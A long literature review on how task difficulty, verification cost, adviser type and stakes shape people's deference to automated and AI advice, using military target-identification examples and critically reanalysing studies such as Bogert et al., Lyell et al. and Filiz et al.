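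None of this shows that people defer too much on hard tasks. *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007), by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, made that claim most directly. Participants estimated, for example, a person's weight from a photograph and saw another participant's estimate. According to the working paper's abstract, which the blog Resource Connection posted in 2006, two studies found that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to seek it out. If this were right, difficulty would change how people use advice even when the relative quality of the advice gave them no reason to.

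There are serious doubts about the data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors disclose who collected the data for their joint papers, Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. He has never had the raw data. He reports that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. Until someone reproduces the results, the paper is poor evidence that people defer too much on hard tasks.

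The simpler claim that deference rises with difficulty does not depend on Gino's data. Spain cites two studies by Wickens and colleagues, from 1999 and 2000. When the task was difficult, operators in these studies depended more on an automated system that pointed out targets.

### The cost of checking

People who can't easily check an aid's advice have a reason to defer to it other than low self-confidence. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments published between 1983 and 2015 in which people could have done the task by hand and could have verified the automation. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 met their criteria, and only six of those concerned healthcare. They rated each task by how demanding it was to confirm that the automation was working correctly, which they called verification complexity.

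Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, although many specialists had thought it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the automation's output was complex to verify. Classifying an aircraft resembles diagnosis in this respect. But the comparison is between studies whose tasks also differed in many other ways, and few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common with the automation than without it. The effort of checking is therefore a plausible cause of automation bias, but the review does not establish that it is one.

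An experiment that varied complexity directly found no increase in deference on more complex tasks. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in Australia to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each case included one dangerous prescription that the student should have refused. Depending on the case, the system gave a correct alert, gave no alert, or missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The simpler cases had six pieces of information and three medicines, and the complex ones had 17 and eight. In some of the simpler cases, a dose-calculation task interrupted the students.

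The system's mistakes had large effects. The table shows the share of students who made each error.

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine: wrong alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: no alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
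| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Students followed most of the false warnings, although the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference. In complex cases, they followed slightly fewer false warnings than in simple ones and missed slightly fewer dangerous medicines when the system failed to warn them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Interruptions made no significant difference either.

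This result provides only limited evidence about difficulty. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in the complex cases (48 per cent) as in the simple ones (46 per cent), so the complex cases were longer but hardly harder on this measure. Complexity also added little work to checking a false warning, because each warning concerned one medicine and gave direct access to its reference entry. Students had to read much the same entry whether the patient was taking three medicines or eight, though a complex case had more patient details to compare it with.

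The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because Lyell and colleagues chose its sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more. A calculation from their published figures suggests that complexity could plausibly have reduced how often people followed false warnings by up to about 15 points, or increased it by up to about five. A rise as large as the seven points estimated for disagreements in the aircraft survey therefore looks unlikely in this task, but a smaller one is possible.

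A follow-up paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), found that fewer students opened the relevant drug references when the system gave wrong alerts than when it gave none, in both simple and complex cases. Those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors of both kinds. This association doesn't establish that skipping the references caused the errors, but it suggests that many students treated the alert as a substitute for checking. The references were a click away, so people may not check even when it takes little effort.

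### Attention and monitoring

Harder tasks can also raise deference by dividing people's attention. A person with several things to do may stop watching an automated system that has worked well so far, which researchers call complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. People monitored worse when the displays were more demanding to watch and when they had used the system for longer. When the system was more reliable, they trusted it more and also monitored worse. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, which appears to report the same two studies, ranks the complexity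 of the monitoring task among the strongest influences on performance.

These studies concern errors of omission, so participants did not give a first answer and then decide whether to change it. People would probably miss more failures on a demanding display even if they did not trust the automation at all, so poorer monitoring alone is not evidence of greater deference. To isolate deference, an experimenter has to compare people with and without the automation at each level of complexity, as Lyell and colleagues did with prescriptions.

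Bailey and Scerbo's findings on reliability apply more directly to military work. A missile warning system that almost never fails gives its operators little practice in noticing failures and some good evidence that they don't need to look for them. Under the formula above, operators should follow such a system in nearly every disagreement. But an operator who has stopped looking forms no judgment of her own to compare with the system's, so she never disagrees with it and can't catch the rare failure.

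### Errors on easy cases

People's deference on hard cases also depends on how they have seen the aid perform on easy ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this with a target detection task and an imperfect automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and some of these errors were false alarms. Participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less than those whose aid had failed only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more often on difficult trials and, as a result, performed worse overall.

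The likely reason is that people can recognize an aid's errors on easy cases. An operator who sees an aid miss a tank on an open road knows it is wrong, and may conclude that it will do no better with a tank under trees. That inference is sound if the same things make a case hard for people and for software, but they may not. Software may miss an obvious tank because of an unusual camera angle and still find hidden ones better than a person would. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling operators specifically where the automation is weak, so that they can better judge when it is likely to outperform them. Their result also gives reason to suspect that the aircraft survey, which put the easier rounds first, understates the effect of difficulty.

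A similar pattern may explain the results of Maltz and Shinar (2003), who varied image quality in a target detection task. Automated cues improved people's performance with poor images but worsened it with clear ones. Maltz and Shinar thought the cues added to people's workload. Spain suggests instead that people noticed the aid's mistakes in the clear images and stopped using it, but missed its mistakes in the poor ones. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

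Spain did measure this in his own experiment with 115 students. They saw simulated radar images for one second each and reported whether an enemy target was present. The aid always reported a possible target, with a stated confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent that matched how often a target was actually present. Half of the images were so distorted that participants did no better than guessing. By the reasoning above, they should have relied more on the aid's figures for those images.

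People's average trust in the aid's diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 5, was slightly lower for the poor images than for the clear ones at every level of the aid's confidence. When the aid was 75 per cent confident, for example, trust averaged 2.99 for poor images and 3.15 for clear ones. People also did not follow the aid more overall when the images were poor. Averaged across the three confidence levels, they reported a target about 51 per cent of the time with either kind of image.

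Some of Spain's figures for the poor images are probably misplaced or wrong. His table shows people reporting a target 55 per cent of the time when the aid was only 25 per cent confident, but 40 per cent of the time when it was 50 per cent confident. His separate measure of people's tendency to report targets implies a rate of about 80 per cent when the aid was 25 per cent confident, although the two measures agree for the clear images. The trust ratings look more reliable, and they suggest that people who are reduced to guessing don't necessarily trust the aid more.

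### Newer experiments

Most later studies also find that deference rises with difficulty, but they do little to separate the causes. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered online experiments on a task with a correct answer. In each, people relied more on an algorithm's advice as the task became harder. The 2022 aircraft survey suggests the same.

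The West Point experiment of May 2025 does not show whether the pattern holds for people with military training, because Kahn and colleagues do not compare the cadets' easier and harder rounds. A new version of the aircraft task could hide a feature and shorten the viewing time separately, to test whether people defer because they can't check the advice or because they are in a hurry.

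## Whether difficulty favours AI advice over human advice

Hard tasks might make people defer more to any adviser, or to AI in particular. An experiment that offers only AI advice can't show which, because deference to the AI would rise in either case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex, which is consistent with both possibilities. The distinction matters when a commander gets conflicting advice from an analyst and a software system. If a poor radar picture makes both more persuasive by the same amount, it gives her no new reason to side with the software.

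### What would count as favouring the AI

To show that difficulty favours the AI, an experimenter needs both kinds of adviser and both easy and hard cases, and then has to compare two changes:

interaction = (AI, hard − AI, easy) − (human, hard − human, easy)

Each term is the amount of deference in that condition. Suppose operators who disagree with an AI adopt its answer 40 per cent of the time when the images are clear and 55 per cent when they are blurred. For a human analyst, the figures are 30 and 45 per cent. Operators defer more when the images are blurred, and they defer more to the AI with both kinds of image, but the interaction is zero because blurring raises deference to each adviser by 15 percentage points. If the AI's figure for blurred images were 65 per cent instead, the interaction would be 10 percentage points.

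Finding a statistically significant effect of difficulty with AI advice and a non-significant one with human advice doesn't show that difficulty favours AI advice, because the two effects may be too close to tell apart. In the aircraft survey, difficulty had similar effects whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

The two advisers also have to be equally accurate at each level of difficulty. If software outperforms analysts in fog, people who turn to it in fog are responding to its accuracy. Matching the advisers' overall accuracy is not enough. An AI that is right on 90 per cent of hard cases and 70 per cent of easy ones has the same average as an analyst with those figures reversed, given equal numbers of each, but a sensible operator would prefer the AI on hard cases and the analyst on easy ones.

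The size of an interaction also depends on whether changes in deference are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If deference to the AI rises from 40 to 60 per cent and deference to the analyst rises from 20 to 40 per cent, both gain 20 points, but deference to the AI grows by half while deference to the analyst doubles.

### Counting people in photographs

Three experiments by Bogert and colleagues test this. About 1,500 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs. They then saw advice and estimated again. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, but was otherwise the same.

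The photographs showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy picture was one quarter of a hard picture, enlarged to the same size, so both versions showed the same scene. The order was random, which avoids one of the problems with the aircraft survey. In the first experiment, people were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard pictures, so these were harder as intended.

In the first experiment, each of 530 people heard from only one kind of adviser, while in the second, each of 514 people heard from both. The advice in these two experiments was always correct. In the third experiment, half of the advice was correct and half was double the true number. The table gives the interaction in each experiment, measured as weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

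| Experiment | Advice | Extra weight for the algorithm on hard pictures | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always correct | 0.036 | 0.004 to 0.068 |
| 2 | Always correct | 0.038 | 0.002 to 0.074 |
| 3 | Half correct, half double the true number | 0.037 | 0.004 to 0.071 |

Each result is only just statistically significant, but together they are more convincing. Pooling the published figures gives an interaction of about 0.037 (interval roughly 0.017 to 0.056), so difficulty favoured the algorithm in this task.

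The effect is small, though. If someone's first estimate is 100 people below the advice, an interaction of 0.037 moves their final estimate up by about four more people. The general effect of difficulty was much larger. In the first experiment, hard pictures raised the weight on the crowd's advice by 0.132 and on the algorithm's by about 0.168, so nearly four-fifths of the increase for the algorithm also occurred for the crowd.

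Bogert and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that people preferred the algorithm only on hard pictures, because its advantage on easy ones was 0.027 and not statistically significant. They probably misread the regression. It appears to let the algorithm's advantage vary with the accuracy of each person's first estimate, in which case 0.027 applies only to the least accurate estimates. For estimates of middling accuracy, the published coefficients imply an advantage of about 0.05 on easy pictures. The average over easy and hard pictures is then almost exactly the 0.069 that they report from their simpler regression. The caption to their graph also describes the difference as significant at both levels of difficulty. People seem to have preferred the algorithm on easy pictures too, and difficulty strengthened that preference.

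In the third experiment, people gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than advice that was twice the correct value. The coefficient for how this difference changed with difficulty is −0.146. On the coding Bogert and colleagues describe, this means that the preference for correct advice disappeared on the hard pictures. This is a concern because people also relied on advice most on those pictures.

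Some earlier research disagrees. Bogert and colleagues cite one experiment in which difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithms, and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. They argue that their study varied difficulty more strongly and precisely. That may explain the first result but probably not the second, because a weak manipulation would not normally reverse an effect.

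### A crowd is not a trained analyst

Officers rarely have to choose between software and the average guess of 5,000 strangers, which is the comparison these experiments used. Bogert (2021) explains the design in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, the dissertation that includes the experiments. Many earlier studies measured only how far people moved from their own judgment towards an algorithm's. Most people are overconfident and would discount advice from anyone, so a small shift in such a study doesn't show that they distrust algorithms. Bogert and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the same advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a crowd. They chose a large crowd because crowds' average guesses are often accurate and people listen more to many advisers than to one.

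A crowd's average guess and an analyst's estimate are accurate for different reasons. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 500 people and their errors are independent, the average of 5,000 guesses has a standard deviation of only 500/√5000, or about seven. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares, so if people generally underestimate dense crowds, the average will be too low by the full amount of that error. A single trained analyst doesn't benefit from averaging, but she may have learned to correct for the shared error.

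Participants probably did not reason this way. They may have pictured 5,000 people as unskilled as themselves. The algorithm was also described as trained on similar images, while the crowd's description included no training, so people facing a hard picture might have moved towards whichever adviser sounded better prepared. The aircraft survey described the AI and the analyst in identical words and found no clear interaction, as this explanation would predict. But the surveys also used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the difference in results.

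More recent experiments suggest that the choice of human adviser makes a large difference. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had students estimate how much of a fake news article humans had written, with the rest produced by GPT-2, an early language model. The students relied more on advice from ChatGPT, and on advice from linguistic experts, than on advice from other students. When people rely more on an algorithm than on their peers, they might therefore do the same with a human expert.

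*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants that included a human expert. Participants gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from an "enterprise" AI, and 0.55 to advice from both a "personal" AI and the expert. The interval for the expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the enterprise AI's lead may be due to chance. On an alternative measure, the expert scored slightly higher than the personal AI (0.44 versus 0.41). These figures are averages over forecasts, so they do not show whether difficulty changes which adviser people prefer, but they suggest that an AI has no large general advantage over a person whom participants regard as an expert.

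### The case for an AI advantage

The usual argument is that people think machines are better than humans at perceptual tasks and at counting, so when a case is hard and they notice that their own answer is unreliable, they turn to the machine for help.

Evidence is mixed on whether people expect machines to be better than humans at looking at images. Madhavan's *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability* (2005) compared human and automated advisers in a luggage-screening task and found that participants always reported more trust in the automated ones. But in Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues' *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (2016), which also used luggage screening, participants initially rated a human expert as more reliable than a machine one. Only 12 people rated each adviser, so this is weak evidence that not everyone expects machines to do better.

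People might also reject a machine they consider capable, simply because they dislike relying on one. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates this dislike from beliefs about ability. In a preregistered online experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This removes one objection to the argument, although evaluating someone else's answer is different from giving up one's own.

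The next step, that people notice their limits on hard cases, has better support, since Bogert and colleagues' participants were less confident about the hard pictures. It is less clear that low confidence draws people to the algorithm. If it did, the algorithm's advantage should be concentrated among people who doubted their estimates, but participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice at every level of initial confidence. Those who received the algorithm's advice also became more confident in their own first estimates as the experiment went on, and still gave the advice more weight. In each of the three experiments, there was no clear difference between more and less accurate participants in how much they preferred the algorithm.

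The last step of the argument has a gap, because self-doubt is a reason to take more advice from everyone and does not obviously explain why the machine's advice should gain more weight than the human's. One possible explanation is that the weight people give to advice depends on their need for help multiplied by how good they think the adviser is. If people gave the crowd's advice a weight of 0.40 on easy pictures, for example, adding the coefficients from the first experiment would give the following weights.

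| Adviser | Easy picture | Hard picture | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.40 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Algorithm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 33% |

The starting weight of 0.40 is invented, but the example shows that the published interaction could arise without any change in what people think of algorithms. Difficulty would raise both advisers' influence by a third, and the algorithm would gain more because it started higher. By the same reasoning, an adviser whom people rate below a human would fall further behind the human on hard cases. If so, military organisations should find out which adviser their operators already prefer, because difficulty will tend to widen that adviser's lead.

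### Visible errors and human experts

An AI may lose its advantage when it gives bad advice. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, people discounted bad advice from both the algorithm and the crowd, but they discounted the algorithm's by about 0.035 more. The algorithm still gained more than the crowd when the pictures were hard.

Research on detecting camouflaged soldiers gives a possible reason for the harsher punishment. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. An automated aid called a contrast detector labelled each slide "present" or "absent".

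In one experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, but this does not follow from the error rates. Anyone who pays attention to an aid will make more errors when it is wrong, even if they rely on it no more than its accuracy warrants.

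In other experiments, the students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would decide how many cafeteria coupons they won. Of those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers. This is closer to refusing to delegate than to rejecting advice case by case, but it shows that people may give little weight to an aid's better record once they have formed their own view. Almost a quarter of the students wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

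In a 2002 article on the same task, the researchers compared automated aids with human ones. Students rated the automated aids more highly but were more likely to underuse them. The researchers attributed this to people expecting automation to be almost perfect, which makes its errors more shocking than human ones.

Madhavan's luggage-screening study suggests that the effect depends on the adviser's supposed expertise. Participants depended more on a "novice" automated aid than on a "novice" human. But when an "expert" aid made errors, they followed it significantly less than an "expert" human. Yet they reported more trust in automation than in humans, so trust again did not match deference.

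This affects how far the counting experiments apply to military work. A crowd of untrained guessers resembles Madhavan's novice human, whom people rank below a machine, while a qualified intelligence analyst resembles the expert, who keeps more authority after making mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn reported a similar pattern in the aircraft survey, but the difference there must have been very small.

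In a study by Goodyear and colleagues, 24 participants lay in a brain scanner and looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, with advice from either a human or a machine expert. The adviser never missed a knife, but 40 per cent of all its advice was false alarms. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the second half of the experiment, those with the human adviser accepted bad advice less often than those with the machine. Their ratings of the human's reliability also fell, having started well above the true figure of 60 per cent.

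The result is fragile. Goodyear and colleagues report a p-value of 0.040 for the difference in the second half, but their test statistic gives about 0.08 on the two-tailed test they say they used. A separate test of whether the two groups changed differently over time was significant. If the finding is real, it may have the same cause as Dzindolet's: participants expected more of the human this time, so the human's errors may have disappointed them more. Goodyear and colleagues also point out that the earlier luggage study included missed targets as well as false alarms, and people may forgive one kind of error more than the other.

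None of these results measures an interaction with difficulty, but they suggest how one could arise. People recognise an adviser's errors more easily on easy cases. If they discount a machine's advice more than a human's after errors they notice, the machine will lose more influence on easy tasks than on hard ones. Difficulty would then appear to favour the AI only because the AI's mistakes were harder to notice. This can't explain the first two counting experiments, in which the advice was never wrong. It could easily happen in intelligence work, where an analyst may never learn whether the building in a blurred image was a command post. Quick feedback, like that in the luggage experiment, would remove most of the effect.

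### Whether the task suits a machine

The type of task may matter more than its difficulty. Bogert's dissertation distinguishes tasks with a correct answer, such as counting people, from creative tasks, which have none, and from decisions such as bail, which weigh the public's safety against the interests of a suspect who may be innocent. He notes that researchers have observed algorithm aversion in joke recommendations, dating and medical advice. Bogert and colleagues accept that counting may be a special case because it is tedious, and that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for tasks that call for negotiation or subjective judgment.

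These types of task also differ in what makes them hard. Counting the people in a photograph is harder with 5,000 than with 50 because there are more of them, so people who think machines handle volume well have more reason to prefer one for the larger crowd. The same largely applies to an analyst counting vehicles in satellite images of a large depot. Judging whether the vehicles are there for an exercise or an invasion is hard because the same evidence supports both readings. More difficulty of that kind might make a human adviser more attractive, particularly one who can explain what she thinks the other side wants.

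Military decisions often combine these tasks. An officer approving a strike may need to know how many people are in a building, who they are, and whether the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. On this reasoning, he might rely on software for the count and a colleague for the rest, and a harder case could strengthen both tendencies. The aircraft task falls in between. It is perceptual and has a correct answer, but it involves recognising a few features rather than processing a large volume of information, so people have less reason to expect a machine to outperform a person when the image is worse.

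Bogert's dissertation examines how the type and difficulty of a task affect people's responses to identical advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a crowd. Because the human adviser is a crowd, the dissertation can't show whether an officer facing a harder judgment would turn to a trained colleague. Beliefs about what machines do well may also have changed since Bogert and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Students in Fu and Hanaki's study were willing to take a chatbot's advice on who had written a piece of text, which is a judgment about language rather than a counting task. Hard decisions about strikes are usually also high-stakes. If risk draws people towards human advisers, as a simulated convoy task suggests, it could cancel any advantage that difficulty gives AI advice.

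## What stakes are and why they might make people cautious

It is hard to test whether people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, because "stakes" covers several things that don't always occur together. People who become more cautious may also be wary of acting at all, rather than of algorithms in particular.

### What can be at stake

Stakes are the size of a decision's consequences, including the harm each kind of error could do. In military decisions, people usually mean harm to others, such as the passengers of an airliner that a ship's crew mistakes for a fighter and shoots down. The crew may also be in danger if the aircraft really is a fighter. These risks can call for opposite actions, because a captain has a reason to fire early if he fears for his ship and a reason to wait if he fears killing civilians.

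Accountability means having to justify a decision to someone afterwards. An officer who expects an inquiry may care about how her choice will look as well as whether it is right. If her decision turns out to be wrong, she can cite an approved aid in her defense if she followed it, but only her own judgment if she overruled it.

Decisions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. An officer can often wait a minute and still fire, but can't undo a missile strike on an airliner. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when attacking a harmless aircraft and missing a real threat would be equally harmful, unless the aircraft might attack within that minute.

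Experimenters can't put participants in real danger, so they usually pay them for accuracy or ask them to imagine serious consequences. The payments are real but small, and they often make both kinds of error equally costly. Imagined consequences can be as serious as the experimenter wants, but a bad choice doesn't actually harm anyone.

### Three ways of being cautious

A cautious operator might take longer to decide, demand more evidence before acting, or reject the AI's advice. She can do any of these without the others. For example, she might study a radar track for twice as long and still follow the AI's advice. Or she might insist on near-certainty before firing, and so hold fire whether software or a colleague recommended the attack.

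How much evidence she should demand depends on what each error would cost. Suppose she thinks an aircraft is hostile with probability p, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If she attacks, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false attack). If she holds fire, it is p × C(missed threat). Attacking has the lower expected cost only when:

p > C(false attack) / [C(false attack) + C(missed threat)]

The table applies this rule to the operator from the earlier section on difficulty, who is right 60 per cent of the time and whose aid is right 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the aid is right about 73 per cent of the time.

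| Cost of a false attack | Cost of a missed threat | Threshold for attacking | Aid labels it hostile, she thought friendly (73% hostile) | Aid labels it friendly, she thought hostile (27% hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Attack | Hold fire |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Attack | Hold fire |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | Attack | Attack |

Doubling the harm from both a false attack and a missed threat leaves the threshold for firing at 0.5, so her decisions stay the same. If a false attack is nine times as harmful as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 0.9. She then holds fire on an aircraft that the aid labels hostile, even though she thinks the aid is probably right. She would hold fire even if she had agreed with the aid from the start, because aircraft that both of them judge hostile are hostile only 86 per cent of the time. A researcher who recorded only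 whether she fired might therefore wrongly conclude that high stakes had made her averse to AI.

When missing a threat is the worse error, the operator attacks even after the aid has labelled the aircraft friendly. Whether higher stakes make her look more or less deferential therefore depends on which error has become more serious and on what the aid recommends. An experiment that averages over "hostile" and "friendly" advice could miss large effects because they cancel out.

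Doubling both losses does give her a reason to take longer. If each error means a loss of 100 units, attacking at 73 per cent has an expected loss of 27, so a check that settled the question would be worth up to 27 units of delay or effort. If each error means a loss of 200, the same check is worth up to 54. Someone who takes the stakes seriously would therefore likely decide more slowly, so slower decisions don't show that she trusts the aid less.

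As with difficulty, only a comparison with identical human advice can show whether stakes change deference to AI in particular. Suppose that when a mistaken attack would do more harm, people follow an AI's "hostile" label 40 per cent of the time instead of 70. If their rate of following a human analyst's label also falls by 30 percentage points, they have become more careful about attacking. If that rate falls only from 70 to 60 per cent, the drop for the AI is 20 points larger, which would be evidence that higher stakes reduce deference to AI in particular.

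### Choosing a human when more is at stake

Much of the evidence that higher stakes make people less willing to rely on AI comes from consumer research. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants and reports that people relied on algorithms less for consequential tasks. However, it focuses on whether a task seems objective or subjective, and gives figures only for that. In one experiment, people saw advertisements for advice from an algorithm or from a human. They clicked on the two about equally often for financial advice (1.6 and 1.8 per cent), but for dating advice they clicked on the algorithm's advertisement 0.5 per cent of the time and on the human's 2.1 per cent. Bad financial advice can easily do more damage than bad dating advice, so in this experiment people avoided the algorithm for what was arguably the less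 consequential task.

Medicine is another common example. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite studies in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and preferred doctors who did not consult algorithms. Medical decisions are personal as well as consequential, so it isn't clear that the stakes caused these preferences.

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run in November 2020 with 143 students at a German university. Each student imagined running a business that provided one of six services, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. Failure could be grave in three of the services (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and was usually minor in the others (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the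 weather). The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

Filiz and colleagues expected students to think harder about the grave decisions and so to choose the algorithm more often. But 49 per cent chose the human experts in the grave scenarios, compared with 29 per cent in the minor ones. Nothing like the threshold for attacking can explain this difference, because students could not hold back and the algorithm was more likely to succeed however serious a failure would be.

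But the scenarios differed in more than their seriousness. A student might avoid a self-driving car because of accidents in the news, or think that criminal cases call for a lawyer's judgment. The details of the task clearly mattered. Castelo and colleagues' participants had strongly preferred a human for tasks like matchmaking, but only a quarter of the students avoided the algorithm for it, perhaps because they knew the algorithm's success rate.

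A follow-up experiment kept the task the same. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, asked 150 students whether a company should base a decision on advice from a management consultant, who was right 60 per cent of the time, or from a computer program, which was right 70 per cent of the time. Half the students read that failure would hardly affect the company, and the other half read that failure could ruin it. The share who chose the consultant was 17 per cent in the first group and 31 per cent in the second.

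This evidence is better but not strong. The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Filiz and colleagues also point out that among the 99 business students, the share choosing the consultant rose from 12 to 36 per cent (p = 0.008). Subtracting these students from the totals shows that the share fell among the other 51, from 30 per cent (7 of 23) to 21 per cent (6 of 28). Filiz and colleagues suggest that business students were more familiar with such decisions, which might explain why the others reacted less, but not why they reacted in the opposite direction. With so few people, the reversal and part of the large effect among the business students could be due to chance.

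Both experiments compare an algorithm with a human, which a test of algorithm aversion requires. But the students chose an adviser before seeing any advice, which is closer to delegation than to deference. Their pay also did not depend on whether the imagined consequences were grave or trivial.

### Responsibility, error and moral judgment

People might prefer a human when more is at stake because they want someone they can hold responsible, because they forgive machines' mistakes less readily, or because they think moral questions call for human discretion. Each of these reasons can explain an effect of stakes only if it matters more as the consequences become more serious.

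The desire for a responsible person is the hardest to test, because responsibility can push a decision-maker either way. A decision-maker who alone will answer for the result may want advice from a person, who can share the blame in a way a computer program cannot. But she may also find it easier to defend following an officially approved system than following her own judgement. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) cites a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate. The survey recorded what managers said they would do, and Haduong and Smith note that nobody observed their actual behaviour.

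Accountability can also give people a selfish reason to reject good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers forecast an uncertain outcome using their own information and an algorithm's signal. Less skilled workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but following it can reveal that they are less skilled, so they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. In this model, workers can reject an algorithm without disliking it or misjudging its accuracy. The same reasoning seems to apply to workers who copy a well-known human expert, so the model better explains why accountable people might reject advice in general than why they would reject a machine's advice in particular.

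What people are accountable for matters too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people accountable for their accuracy over-relied on automation less often and made fewer errors of commission (cited in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). Accountability improved their reliance on automation rather than making them averse to it. An officer has a reason to check the aid if she expects her superiors to judge whether she was right, but she may have a reason to ignore it if she expects them to judge how competent she looks.

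There is good evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes an influential study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. This happened even in a task where the human made nearly twice as much error. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms' advice partly because they believe that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn reduced this avoidance.

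These studies concern what happens after people see errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain that other researchers often cite the Dietvorst study as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. The Dietvorst study also doesn't show that people forgive machines less when an error is more serious. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova tested this with written scenarios in which an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, had larger or smaller consequences. Filiz and colleagues report that the size of the consequences had no effect on aversion in that study. The students in Filiz's own experiments saw only success rates before choosing, not errors, so disappointment with a particular machine can't explain their choices.

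Some people may consider AI itself risky, whatever the task. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found in five survey experiments that politically conservative participants trusted AI less, and that their perception of AI as riskier accounted for the link. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could well object to it most where mistakes matter most, but her stronger objection would come from beliefs about AI she already held.

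The preference for human discretion in moral matters has the most direct support, although it seems to weaken when people see the AI's advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 readers' dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column and randomly divided 642 participants into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose advice from a human expert over advice from an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, labelled by source, and chose the columnist's 53.2 per cent of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose the columnist's 46.3 per cent of the time.

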